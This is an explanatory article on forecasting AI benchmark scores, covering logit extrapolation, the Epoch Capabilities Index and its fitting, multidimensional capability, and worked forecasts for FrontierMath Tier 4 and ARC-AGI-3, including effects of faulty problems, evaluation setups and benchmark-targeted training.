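# Forecasting AI capabilities from one benchmark or from a composite index, and the problem of several capability dimensions

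## What are a benchmark score, a composite index and a capability dimension?

Forecasting AI capabilities means estimating how well future AI models will do at tasks such as writing software, solving mathematical problems or interpreting images. Most of the data for these forecasts comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score AI models, usually by the percentage that each model solves. Each question or task in a benchmark is called an item. GSM8K consists of school arithmetic word problems, while SWE-bench Verified consists of real software bugs that a model has to fix. To forecast next year's score on a benchmark, a forecaster can extrapolate from its past scores. The forecaster can also forecast a composite index, which is one number per model computed from scores on many benchmarks, and then convert that number into a score on the benchmark. Whether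 the indirect method helps depends largely on whether one number is enough to describe what a model can do.

### Why scores follow an S-curve

OTIS Mock AIME is a set of practice papers for an American school mathematics competition. In data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, GPT-4 scored 1% on it in March 2023. Sixteen months later the best score in the data was still only 10%, from Llama 3.1 405B. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, scored much higher, with 47% for o1-mini in September 2024 and 73% for o1 that December. Scores then rose more slowly, to 84% for o3 in April 2025 and 91% for GPT-5 in August.

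An S-curve has a long flat start, a steep middle and a flat end. Benchmark scores likely follow this shape because a benchmark barely distinguishes between models for which it is far too hard or far too easy. A weak model and a much weaker one both fail nearly every item, and two very strong models both solve nearly every item. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) assumes that between these extremes, a model's score rises roughly in line with its capability. Plotting score against capability then gives a sloped line between two flat ones, and smoothing the two corners turns it into an S-curve. If capability also grows at a steady pace, the best scores plotted against time form the same shape.

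The middle is steeper when the questions are closer in difficulty. The LessWrong post *A benchmark is a sensor* describes a hypothetical benchmark of 1,000 questions. If all of them are about equally hard, the score rises sharply as models pass that level, and small differences between models near it show clearly. If the questions vary from very easy to very hard, the score rises slowly over a wide range, but the measurement at any one level is noisier because few questions are at that level.

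Not all real benchmarks follow an S-curve from 0% to 100%. As Ho and colleagues note, guessing alone earns 25% on multiple-choice questions with four options, and errors in the answer key can keep even a perfect model below 100%. The S-shape is also uncertain. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, fitted several curves to the record scores on five well-known benchmarks. A symmetrical S-curve fitted best for two of them and an asymmetrical one for a third. A straight line fitted better for GSM8K and for MATH, a set of competition problems. But each fit used at most ten records, and the middle of an S-curve looks much like a straight line.

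A benchmark has saturated once the best models have similar scores near the top of its scale. Krakauer puts the threshold at 90%. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) describes saturation as a loss of separation among the top models, which can happen even if none of them has mastered the task. Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years.

Forecasters often straighten the S-curve before they extend it. The tool for this is the logit, which for a score p (written as a fraction) is

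logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)),

the natural logarithm of the share solved divided by the share failed. A score of 50% has a logit of 0. A score of 5% has a logit of about −2.94, and 95% has one of about 2.94. On this scale an S-curve of the standard symmetrical kind (the logistic curve) becomes a straight line.

The change of scale makes a large difference to the OTIS scores. The gain from GPT-4's 1% to Llama's 10% is 9 percentage points, and the gain from o1-mini's 47% to GPT-5's 91% is 44, but in logits both are about 2.4. Someone watching the percentages would have seen very little change before September 2024. However, near 0% or 100%, a tiny change in the score moves the logit a long way. Rounding 1.4% down to 1% shifts it by a third of a unit, and a score of exactly 0% or 100% has no finite logit.

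### What a composite index is for

A saturated benchmark cannot show whether next year's models are better than this year's, and a new, very hard benchmark could not have distinguished between the models of three years ago. Evaluators also don't run every model on every benchmark. Comparing models across several years therefore requires a way to combine results from different benchmarks.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its index draws on item response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. If some students sat both exams, their results show how much harder one was, and that makes everyone else's marks comparable.

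Models can be compared in the same way. In Epoch AI's data on mathematics benchmarks, LLaMA-7B, a small model from February 2023, has a score of 11% on GSM8K but none on OTIS Mock AIME, while GPT-5 has a score of 91% on OTIS but none on GSM8K. GPT-4 links the two benchmarks. It scored 92% on GSM8K and 1% on OTIS, so OTIS must be far harder. GPT-5's 91% on OTIS therefore represents much more capability than GPT-4's 92% on GSM8K, although the two percentages are nearly equal. An index makes such comparisons across dozens of benchmarks at once, using links through many models.

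The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a composite index that combined 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview* of it. Its scale is arbitrary, like a temperature scale. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and scores every other model relative to those two. The scale has no maximum. When models saturate one benchmark, harder ones extend the scale upward, so the index can remain useful after some of its benchmarks no longer are. Epoch AI found that the highest ECI score has risen in a nearly straight line since September 2024, at 14 points a year.

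An S-curve also converts an index value back into an expected score on any benchmark in the collection. Each benchmark's curve has a difficulty, which is the index value at which the expected score is 50%, and a slope, which sets how fast the score rises around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the same difficulty to WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a collection of abstract puzzles. But raising the expected score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. At 14 points a year, that rise would take two and a half years on WeirdML and less than a year on ARC-AGI.

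Epoch AI says its index measures "general capability", but the index summarises benchmark results, and a model that excels in one narrow field can get a low value. A high value also does not guarantee good work on other tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's offices. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

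### What a capability dimension is

A capability dimension is an ability that nobody observes directly, on which models differ and which helps to explain their scores. The idea is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose that four models, A to D, take two coding benchmarks and two vision benchmarks, with these results:

| Model | Model's number | Coding 1 | Coding 2 | Vision 1 | Vision 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
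| A | −1 | 27% | 5% | 50% | 12% |
| B | 0 | 50% | 12% | 73% | 27% |
| C | 1 | 73% | 27% | 88% | 50% |
| D | 2 | 88% | 50% | 95% | 73% |
| *Benchmark's difficulty* | | *0* | *2* | *−1* | *1* |

Every benchmark ranks the models in the same order, and one number per model is enough to explain all the scores once each benchmark's difficulty is known. The model's number minus the benchmark's difficulty is the logit of its score. On Coding 2, Model D has a logit of 2 − 2 = 0, which is a score of 50%, and Model A has a logit of −1 − 2 = −3, which is about 5%. The same calculation gives the other fourteen scores. These benchmarks are unidimensional, meaning that a single capability dimension explains the scores.

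Now leave the coding scores alone and turn the vision scores upside down:

| Model | Coding 1 | Coding 2 | Vision 1 | Vision 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 27% | 5% | 95% | 73% |
| B | 50% | 12% | 88% | 50% |
| C | 73% | 27% | 73% | 27% |
| D | 88% | 50% | 50% | 12% |

Model A is hard to summarize with a single number because it is the worst of the four models at coding and the best at vision. Averaging each model's four logits gives all four models an index of exactly zero. The index therefore predicts the same score for every model on a given benchmark. On Coding 1 it predicts about 62%, while the true scores run from 27% to 88%. An index that allows benchmarks to differ in slope could match the coding scores perfectly, but it would then predict the same score for every model on each vision benchmark, which moves the error to the vision scores.

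A single number would fit this table too if the vision curves could slope downward, so that a higher number meant a lower vision score. But that number would measure a leaning towards coding, which is hardly a capability. Epoch AI's method rules out this fit by allowing only positive slopes. A fifth model that was good at both coding and vision would also rule it out, because it would have D's coding scores and A's vision scores, and no single number could match both.

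The second table is multidimensional, and it is easy to reproduce with two numbers per model, one for coding and one for vision. A benchmark's loading on a dimension is how strongly its scores depend on that dimension, so Coding 1 has a high loading on coding and a loading of zero on vision. Many real tasks would depend on both dimensions. For example, a benchmark of difficulty 0 on which models write code from a drawing might have a loading of one half on each. Model A's numbers are −1 for coding and 2 for vision, which average to 0.5. The other three models' numbers have the same average, so all four models would score 62%, and this benchmark alone would not show how different they are.

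Researchers have to estimate loadings from the scores. Krakauer uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. Each benchmark's weight in that combination is its loading. A dimension found this way is a statistical pattern and may not correspond to any single ability in the models. Scores can rise and fall together because developers train their models on similar text, or because later models are better at everything.

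Residuals usually give the first sign that one number is not enough. A residual is a model's actual score minus the score its index value predicts. In the second table, with every model at zero, model A has a residual of −35 percentage points on Coding 1 and +35 on Vision 2. Ho and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in real results. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its index value predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests image understanding, Gemini models beat their predictions and several Claude models fell short. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that the two companies optimise for different things, which seems about right given that it comes from a handful of models on two benchmarks.

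A single large residual is weak evidence of a second capability dimension. On OTIS Mock AIME, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 9% and Llama 4 Maverick scored 21%, although Epoch AI gave both an index value of 133.6. A curve that predicts the score from the index alone gives both models the same prediction, so it can't be right about both. The gap might reflect a second dimension, but it might also come from the prompt, the time allowed for reasoning or luck. It is stronger evidence if the same models consistently score above the curve, or consistently below it, on benchmarks of the same kind.

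One way to look for such patterns is to recompute a model's index from a single field, as Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* does for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports a general index of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra scored 170 in mathematics, which was a record, but in software engineering it scored 164 and Fable 167. That three-point gap is roughly eleven weeks of progress at the recent pace. It is much smaller than the mirror-image differences in the invented table, but it means that the general index ranks the wrong model first for software engineering.

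### Two routes to a forecast

Direct extrapolation fits a curve to a benchmark's past scores and extends it to the forecast date. An index-based forecast extends the trend of a composite index to that date, then converts the index value into a benchmark score. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) call these the "one-step" and "two-step" approaches and apply both to frontier models, which are those among the most capable at their release.

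Pimpale and colleagues give three reasons for forecasting in two steps rather than one. A general capability may underlie most of the scores. The intermediate number may also make the forecast more stable, for example by making the computing power used for differently trained models comparable. And there may be more data for one of the two steps than for the direct route. For a new benchmark, the third reason probably matters most. If evaluators have run only three models on it, direct extrapolation relies on three data points, while the index has a trend based on many models and dozens of other tests. The three scores are then needed only to place the benchmark on the index's scale.

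That saving depends on the scores reflecting a general capability. If the new benchmark resembled Coding 2 in the second invented table, an index that rated all four models equal would not help forecast it, however much data the index used. In a footnote, Ho and colleagues suggest using the index trend to forecast individual benchmarks, especially those with few evaluations, but add that extrapolating the benchmark's own data may be better where capability is multidimensional. They do not say how many evaluations count as few, or how strong a second dimension has to be before it outweighs the extra data. It therefore remains unclear which method is more accurate under what conditions.

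## How is a single benchmark extrapolated, and where does that go wrong?

Direct extrapolation needs only the benchmark's own scores and the models' release dates. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a good example because it went from nearly unsolved to saturated in fourteen months. It is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of unpublished mathematics problems. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of the Tier 4 problems, and each problem condenses a few weeks of research into a question whose answer a computer can check. Epoch AI scored models on 48 of the original 50 problems because the other two were public.

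### Fitting a line to the records

A forecaster predicting the best score at a future date starts with the record-setting models. Pimpale and colleagues keep a model only if no earlier model scored higher. This leaves few data points and favours lucky runs. GPT-5 Pro set the Tier 4 record by solving six problems, one more than Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A second run also solved six problems, but not the same six.

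The next step is to convert each record into a logit:

| Month | System | Score | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best score at launch | about 5% | −2.94 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 6 of 48 (13%) | −1.95 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 9 of 48 (19%) | −1.47 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 15 of 48 (31%) | −0.79 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 18 of 48 (38%) | −0.51 |
| May 2026 | AI co-mathematician | 23 of 48 (48%) | −0.08 |

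The first score comes from QbitAI and the last from *AI co-mathematician* (2026). Epoch AI published the other four in *FrontierMath Tier 4: Battle Royale*, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

The forecaster then fits a straight line,

logit(p) = a + bt,

where t is the time in months and b is the gain in logits per month. To get a forecast, extend the line to the target date and turn the result back into a score with p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bt)).

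Two points are enough for a rough version. Between July 2025 and May 2026 the logit rose from −2.94 to −0.08, or about 0.29 a month. Four more months at that pace give 1.07, which is a score of 74% for September 2026. A least-squares line through all six records has a slope of 0.26 and gives 75%. (A straight line through the two percentages, without logits, would give 65%.)

The actual result was much higher. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, a figure QbitAI attributes to OpenAI. The line through the six records doesn't reach that level until about July 2027.

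Forecasters can also put training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) on the horizontal axis, usually on a logarithmic scale. This links scores to something developers control, but predicting when a model will reach a given score then also requires a forecast of how fast compute will grow. Pimpale and colleagues dropped compute from their forecasts of newer benchmarks because developers no longer publish the figure for most frontier models. They suggest that release date works as a stand-in for both compute and better algorithms.

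### How wide the interval should be

The six records don't lie exactly on the line, and their scatter shows how uncertain the slope is. If s is the typical distance of a record from the line, in logits, the standard error of the slope is

SE(b) = s / √S, where S = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)².

Here tᵢ is the date of each record and t̄ is their average. S grows with the number of records and with the square of the time they span. Spreading the same number of records over twice the time therefore halves the standard error, while doubling their number within the same period cuts it by only about 30%. Ten records from one spring may give a less precise slope than four spread over two years.

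For Tier 4, s is 0.35 and S is 75, so the standard error is about 0.04 logits a month on a slope of 0.26. That looks precise, but a forecast is also uncertain because the next record will have its own scatter, and because any error in the slope grows with distance. The standard error of a forecast for date t* is

s × √(1 + 1/n + (t* − t̄)² / S),

where n is the number of records. This comes to 0.54 logits for September 2026. A 95% interval multiplies it by a factor from the t-distribution, which is 2.8 for six records but 12.7 for three, because three records say very little about their own scatter. A line through two points has no scatter at all, so it gives no interval.

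With six records, the interval for September 2026 runs from 41% to 93%. The reported 97.6% is above even that wide range. The formula accounts only for scatter around the line, and assumes that the trend stays linear and the test doesn't change.

Pimpale and colleagues get an interval another way, with the bootstrap. They resample the set of models at random 10,000 times, refit the curves each time and look at the spread of the results. When they forecast the date at which a score would reach some threshold, the spread had a longer tail towards late dates. This is expected because the waiting time is the remaining distance to the threshold divided by the slope, so if the slope might be close to zero, the date might be very far off.

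### Faulty problems and the ceiling they create

Part of the miss on Tier 4 probably came from the test itself. Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* on 11 May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and said it believed most of the flags were valid. The corrected version followed on 12 June. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that Epoch AI corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed 7, which left 43. The records up to May and the September score therefore come from different sets of problems.

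A perfect mathematician might have scored only about 62% on the old set, because 19 of its 50 problems were faulty. If so, the May 2026 score of 48% was already more than three quarters of the highest possible score.

A forecaster can allow for this by replacing the ordinary logit with

ln((p − g) / (c − p)),

where c is the highest score a perfect model could get and g is the score from guessing. For Tier 4, where guessing earns almost nothing, g can be zero. Setting c to 0.62 and refitting the six records gives a forecast of 93% for a corrected set, with a 95% interval from 76% to 98%. The reported score falls inside it.

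This calculation relies partly on hindsight, but a forecaster who read the notice in May and set the ceiling at two thirds would have got 91%. The calculation also assumes that no model ever received credit on a faulty problem and that the repaired problems are about as hard as the others. Both assumptions may be somewhat wrong. Scoring the same older models on both versions of the benchmark would be a cleaner check.

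Forecasters could not have found the ceiling from the early scores, because at 5% or 13% a curve heading for 62% looks almost the same as one heading for 100%. They would have needed other evidence, such as an audit of the answer key. The guessing floor is easier to work out. On a four-option multiple-choice test, a score of 30% has an ordinary logit of −0.85, but correcting for the 25% expected from guessing lowers it to −2.6. A forecaster who skips this correction will think that models are much further up the curve than they are.

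### Why scores near zero carry almost no trend

On a test of 48 problems, the difference between solving one and solving two is 0.71 logits, or nearly three months of progress at the Tier 4 pace. The difference between solving 24 and solving 25 is only 0.08. A little luck therefore matters most at the start of the curve, where a forecaster also has the fewest data points. When Tier 4 launched, models had solved three problems between them across all runs. QbitAI adds that even those solutions relied on correct assumptions that the models hadn't justified.

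ARC-AGI-3 is a more extreme example. Its small grid-based games come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best frontier system scored 0.50% in March 2026, while people could solve every game. Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% for Astra on the foundation's like-for-like setup.

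In March there was no slope to extend. A forecaster who borrowed the Tier 4 slope of 0.26 logits a month and started from a logit of −5.29 would have predicted −3.74 after six months, or a score of about 2%. The actual rise was nearly four times as fast. A more exact starting score would not have helped much either. Scores of 0.25% and 1% both look like failure, but their logits differ by 1.4, which is over five months of progress at the Tier 4 rate.

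The scoring rule partly explains the long flat start. ARC Prize divides the number of moves a person needs by the number a system makes, and squares the result. A system that takes ten times as many moves as a person to finish a level earns about 1%, so going from failing a level to finishing it very inefficiently barely raises the score. Pimpale and colleagues cite Schaeffer and others (2023), who found more generally that a sudden jump on one measure can be a smooth rise on another.

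Performance on a game may also depend almost entirely on whether the model understands it. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model grasps how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. Before launch, ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more moves than people, even in games they could finish. If many games become solvable at around the same level of capability, the middle of the S-curve is very steep, and forecasters can't estimate how steep from the flat part.

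Researchers knew about this problem before either benchmark existed. In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?*, Owen (2024) related scores on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, to training compute. According to Pimpale and colleagues, he could predict the combined score but not the scores on individual tasks. Ho and colleagues credit him with observing that forecasting is especially hard before the steep part of the curve begins.

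In a later backtest on 38 models and six benchmarks, Pimpale and colleagues found that direct extrapolation from either compute or release date had a typical error of about 12 percentage points, while their best two-step method had an error of about 8. That is accurate enough for many purposes, but some of the test windows covered only two months, so the result is weak evidence about forecasts a year ahead. Nearly all of the models also predate the spread of reasoning models, and Pimpale and colleagues warn that this shift could make their forecasts too low. Astra's results on Tier 4 and ARC-AGI-3 suggest that errors can be far larger than 12 points when a forecast starts from a low score or the test changes during the forecast period.

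### When the setup changes along with the models

A benchmark score depends on the model's tools, prompt and budget as well as the model itself. The last record in the Tier 4 table, 48%, came from a multi-part system that pursues several lines of investigation in parallel and repeatedly reviews its own work. Its base model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 19% alone. On the fitted line, that difference equals about five months of progress, even though the underlying model is the same. Epoch AI ran the evaluation itself and kept the problems hidden from the developers, so there is little reason to doubt the score, but it doesn't belong in the same series as scores from single models. Leaving it out raises the September forecast from 75% to 81%.

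The single-model scores aren't fully comparable either. Epoch AI increased the token budget, which limits how much text a model can read and write during a problem, tenfold in November 2025, according to its changelog for the old version. It then reran only a selection of recent, strong models. Technical faults also affected some results. Three of Gemini 3 Pro's 48 attempts were counted as wrong because of connection errors, so its 9 correct answers could have been as many as 12. GPT-5.2 Pro timed out in the usual setup, so Epoch AI had to enter the problems by hand on the ChatGPT website.

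On ARC-AGI-3, the software around a model can change its score as much as half a year of progress does. ARC Prize's Standard setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. A second setup, the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long conversations. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard setup and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. That gap is 6.4 logits, while the best score rose by 5.8 logits from March to September. Within the Standard setup, ARC Prize reports scores for Astra from 17.5% to 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed.

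TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many press reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard setup, so it should have been compared with Astra's 62.7% on that setup.

One remedy is to keep a separate series for each kind of setup. On SWE-bench Verified, Pimpale and colleagues got about 33% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a simple set of tools, while the best public setup known to use that model reached 62%. They therefore made one forecast for simple setups and another for heavily optimised ones. The drawback is that a separate series has fewer points or, in the optimised case, still combines results from different setups.

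### Training aimed at the benchmark

Developers may also train their models on material that resembles the test, even when the test problems are private. The ARC Prize Foundation describes how this could work for ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the two earlier puzzle collections. A developer asks a model to invent and solve more puzzles of the same type, checks the solutions automatically, and trains on the successful reasoning. Repeating this can produce millions of puzzles, some of them close to the private ones.

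The foundation believes that something like this happened, whether or not developers intended it. Its main evidence is a reasoning trace in which Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's number codes for colours, although neither the codes nor the benchmark appeared in the prompt. This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC material in training, but it doesn't show how much of the score came from that exposure.

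FrontierMath allows a more direct check for memorised answers. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has access to 28 of the 48 problems in the old Tier 4 set, with solutions, while Epoch AI withholds the other 20. A model that had learned the accessible answers should do better on those 28. Epoch AI found the reverse for GPT-5.2 Pro, which solved 5 of the 28 and 10 of the 20. GPT-5.4 Pro also did better on the withheld problems, solving 7 of the 28 and 11 of the 20, although Epoch AI notes that this difference is not statistically significant. So memorised answers are unlikely to explain the records up to March 2026. The check can't rule out broader training on research-level mathematics, which would raise scores on both sets of problems.

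Training aimed at a benchmark can make scores rise faster, starting at a date unrelated to the earlier trend. It can also raise scores much more than it improves the ability the benchmark is meant to measure, so a forecast that scores will reach 90% may come true without a comparable gain in that ability.

### Tasks that models cannot do yet

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, objects to extrapolation more broadly. He accepts that it often works for tasks that AI already does with some minimal competence, but argues that it anchors forecasters to present abilities, so they underestimate what future systems will do on tasks where current ones fail completely. As an example, he reproduces a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and couldn't do. The table omits programming, mathematics and question answering, which seemed central by 2025.

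For such tasks, Erdil prefers to reason from the resources a human brain uses, including its computing power and the amount of data a person learns from. He argues that most of these are now within reach of AI developers, so the main thing missing is a good enough learning algorithm. He concludes that there is at least a 10% chance that human-level AI arrives by 2030. This approach corrects for the habit of treating a score of zero as a sign that a task will always be hard. But it gives very wide ranges and no benchmark scores, so nobody could have used it to predict whether the ARC-AGI-3 score would be 2% or 60% in September.

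Expert judgement about difficulty hasn't been a reliable substitute either. A mathematician who wrote problems for Tier 4 recalls in *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) that people expected models to stay below 5% on the easier Tiers 1 to 3 for years. Models reached 10% to 25% within months. Epoch AI wrote that AI might not solve some Tier 4 problems for decades, but by September 2026 AI systems had solved every one of them at least once. The logit line was also too low, but it approached saturation within about two years of launch.

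Epoch AI has since added FrontierMath Erdős, which asks for complete, machine-checkable proofs of open problems. Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, according to QbitAI. This single score, close to zero, again gives no trend to extend.

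## How is a composite index built, and how does it forecast a single benchmark?

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses one formula for every model and every benchmark:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x).

C_m is the capability of model m, which is its index value. D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b is its slope. σ is the standard S-curve, the inverse of the logit, so the logit of a score equals α_b(C_m − D_b).

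GPT-5, for example, has an index value of 150. Epoch AI gives ARC-AGI a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21, so GPT-5's logit on ARC-AGI is 0.21 × (150 − 145.4) = 0.97, which corresponds to an expected score of 72%. WeirdML has the same difficulty but a slope of only 0.08, so the logit is 0.37 and the expected score is 59%. A model with an index value of 140 has a lower expected score on ARC-AGI (25%) than on WeirdML (39%).

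### Putting models and benchmarks on one scale

The capabilities, difficulties and slopes are not known in advance, so all three have to be estimated from the scores. This relies on models with scores on more than one benchmark, which link those benchmarks as GPT-4 links GSM8K and OTIS Mock AIME.

Suppose every slope is 1. On a first benchmark, model A scores 27% and model B scores 73%. Their logits are −1 and +1, so B is two units more capable than A. On a second benchmark, B scores 12% and model C scores 50%, with logits of −2 and 0, so C is two units more capable than B. C is therefore four units more capable than A, although A and C never took the same test. B's two scores also show that the second benchmark is three units harder than the first.

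If the slopes are unknown, a single linking model isn't enough to determine how far apart B and C are. If the second benchmark's slope were 0.5, the same scores would put C four units above B instead of two, and the data couldn't rule that out. More models have to be tested on both benchmarks before the slopes can be determined.

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They used these scores to estimate 179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes, so there are about five scores for each of the 255 unknowns. A computer searches for the values that minimize the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a mild penalty on extreme values. This usually takes a few seconds.

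Two of the 255 numbers have to be set by convention, because the scores can't determine where zero is or how large a unit is. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction, since the formula uses only the difference between them. Doubling all the capabilities and difficulties while halving all the slopes also changes no prediction. Ho and colleagues set the zero and the unit by giving WinoGrande, a set of common-sense language puzzles, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI's published index instead fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

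In the paper's units those two models are at 1.81 and 2.65. A gap of 0.84 units thus corresponds to 20 index points, and one unit is worth about 24 points. (The conversion is approximate, since the two fits use different data.)

Ho and colleagues dropped every model with three or fewer scores. A model with a single score adds one unknown and one data point, so the fit can always match that score exactly by adjusting the model's index value. The score therefore gives no information about how the benchmarks compare, and if it was lucky, the index value will be too high because there are no other scores to correct it. When Ho and colleagues relaxed the rule, the overall results stayed similar, but more models were implausibly far from the rest.

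### The current version

The collection has grown since the paper. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and reports index values for 264 models. Before fitting, Epoch AI rescales the scores so that 0 is random guessing and 1 is the highest score possible given errors in the test. For the old version of FrontierMath Tier 4, it assumes that 40% of the problems were faulty. If a model has scores from several settings, such as different amounts of reasoning, the fit uses only the best one. An index-based forecast therefore predicts what a model can score in a favourable setting.

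The formula is unchanged, but Epoch AI now fits it with Bayesian statistics, which produce a range of plausible values for each unknown instead of one best value. The published index value is the average of that range, and a 90% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 5%. The method also estimates how noisy each benchmark is. Around an expected score μ, it assumes that actual scores scatter with a standard deviation of

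2σ_b √(μ(1 − μ)),

where σ_b is the benchmark's noise at an expected score of 50%. The scatter shrinks towards 0% and 100%, where there is less room for it. A model now needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%.

Some of the intervals are wide. In Epoch AI's table of September 2026, Claude Fable 5 scores 162.5, with an interval from 159.3 to 165.8, which spans more than five months of progress at the recent pace. GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have no interval because they define the scale, and every other interval describes a model's position relative to those two.

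The fit does not use release dates or training compute, so if the record index value rises in a straight line over time, that trend comes from the data and is not built into the method.

### From the trend to a score

An index-based forecast starts by extending the trend in the best index value. Ho and colleagues estimate that this value rises by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about 13 index points (11 to 16). Later estimates from Epoch AI are close to this. *Machine Learning Trends* gave 15.5 points a year in December 2025 (90% interval 13 to 18). *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* gives about 15 points a year since April 2024, up from about 8 before that. The figure of 14 quoted earlier covers the period since September 2024.

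The second step puts the forecast index value into the benchmark's curve. If the record stands at C₀ today and rises by g points a year, the forecast for t years ahead is

logit(p) = α_b(C₀ + gt − D_b).

FrontierMath Tier 4, which already has a direct forecast, illustrates this method. A forecaster in May 2026 would have had twelve record index values since the first reasoning models, from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. A least-squares line through these record values from Epoch AI rises by 14 points a year and reaches 165.1 at the start of September 2026.

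Next comes the curve. Four of the record scores from the previous section belong to single models that have an index value:

| Model | Index value | Tier 4 score | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | 150.3 | 13% | −1.95 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 | 19% | −1.47 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 31% | −0.79 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | 38% | −0.51 |

A straight line through the logits gives a slope of 0.181 and a difficulty of 160.7. The forecast logit for September is 0.181 × (165.1 − 160.7) = 0.80, which corresponds to a score of 69%. Allowing for 40% faulty problems, as Epoch AI does, raises the forecast to 90% on a corrected test. Direct extrapolation gave 75% and 93%, respectively. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%.

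The first step was off by less than one point. The line gave 165.1, and Lee's figure for Astra's index is 166. Putting 166 into the curve would have raised the forecast only from 69% to 72%, so nearly all of the error came from the curve and the faulty problems. This isn't a fair test of the method, though, because Epoch AI computed the index values after the event and Tier 4 is itself one of the benchmarks in the index.

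The two routes gave similar forecasts because both produce a straight line in logits over time. For the index route, this holds when the index itself rises in a straight line, and the slope is then α_b × g. The routes differ only in where the line's slope and position come from. The index route can also use any model's score to locate the curve, including models that never set a record. I used only four records in the example, so the curve is very uncertain.

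 The scatter of those four records alone gives a 95% interval from 27% to 93% for September, before any doubt about the index itself.

Errors in forecasting the index matter more on benchmarks whose scores rise steeply with it. If the forecast index value is three points too low, a score that should be forecast at 50% is forecast at 44% on WeirdML but 35% on ARC-AGI. The possible error in the index also grows the further ahead the forecast goes. Ho and colleagues extended their trend by three years, to October 2028, which adds 1.65 units. Their interval for the pace of progress implies a gain of 32 to 48 index points. This 16-point spread is wider than the range over which the ARC-AGI score rises from 20% to 80%.

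### How much one score reveals

The curve also works in reverse. Solving the formula for capability gives

C_m = D_b + logit(p) / α_b,

so a single score p is an estimate of a model's index value. Its precision depends on how steep the curve is at that score. The steepness is α_b p(1 − p), and dividing the noise in the score by it gives the uncertainty in index points:

2σ_b / (α_b √(p(1 − p))).

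The table applies this to the two benchmarks above, with an assumed noise of 10 percentage points at the midpoint. Epoch AI centres its starting assumption for a typical benchmark on the same value.

| Score | ARC-AGI | WeirdML |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | ±1.9 points | ±5.0 points |
| 80% | ±2.4 points | ±6.3 points |
| 95% | ±4.4 points | ±11.5 points |
| 99% | ±9.6 points | ±25 points |

A score of 50% on ARC-AGI locates a model to within about seven weeks of progress, while a score of 99% locates it only to within eight months. Scores near zero are similarly imprecise because the formula is symmetrical.

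An index needs both steep and less steep benchmarks, because a steep benchmark is more precise but only over a short range. A model with an index value of 165 would score about 98% on ARC-AGI, the steeper benchmark, and 83% on WeirdML. At that level, WeirdML gives a slightly more precise estimate of the model's index value (±6.6 points, against ±7.6 for ARC-AGI).

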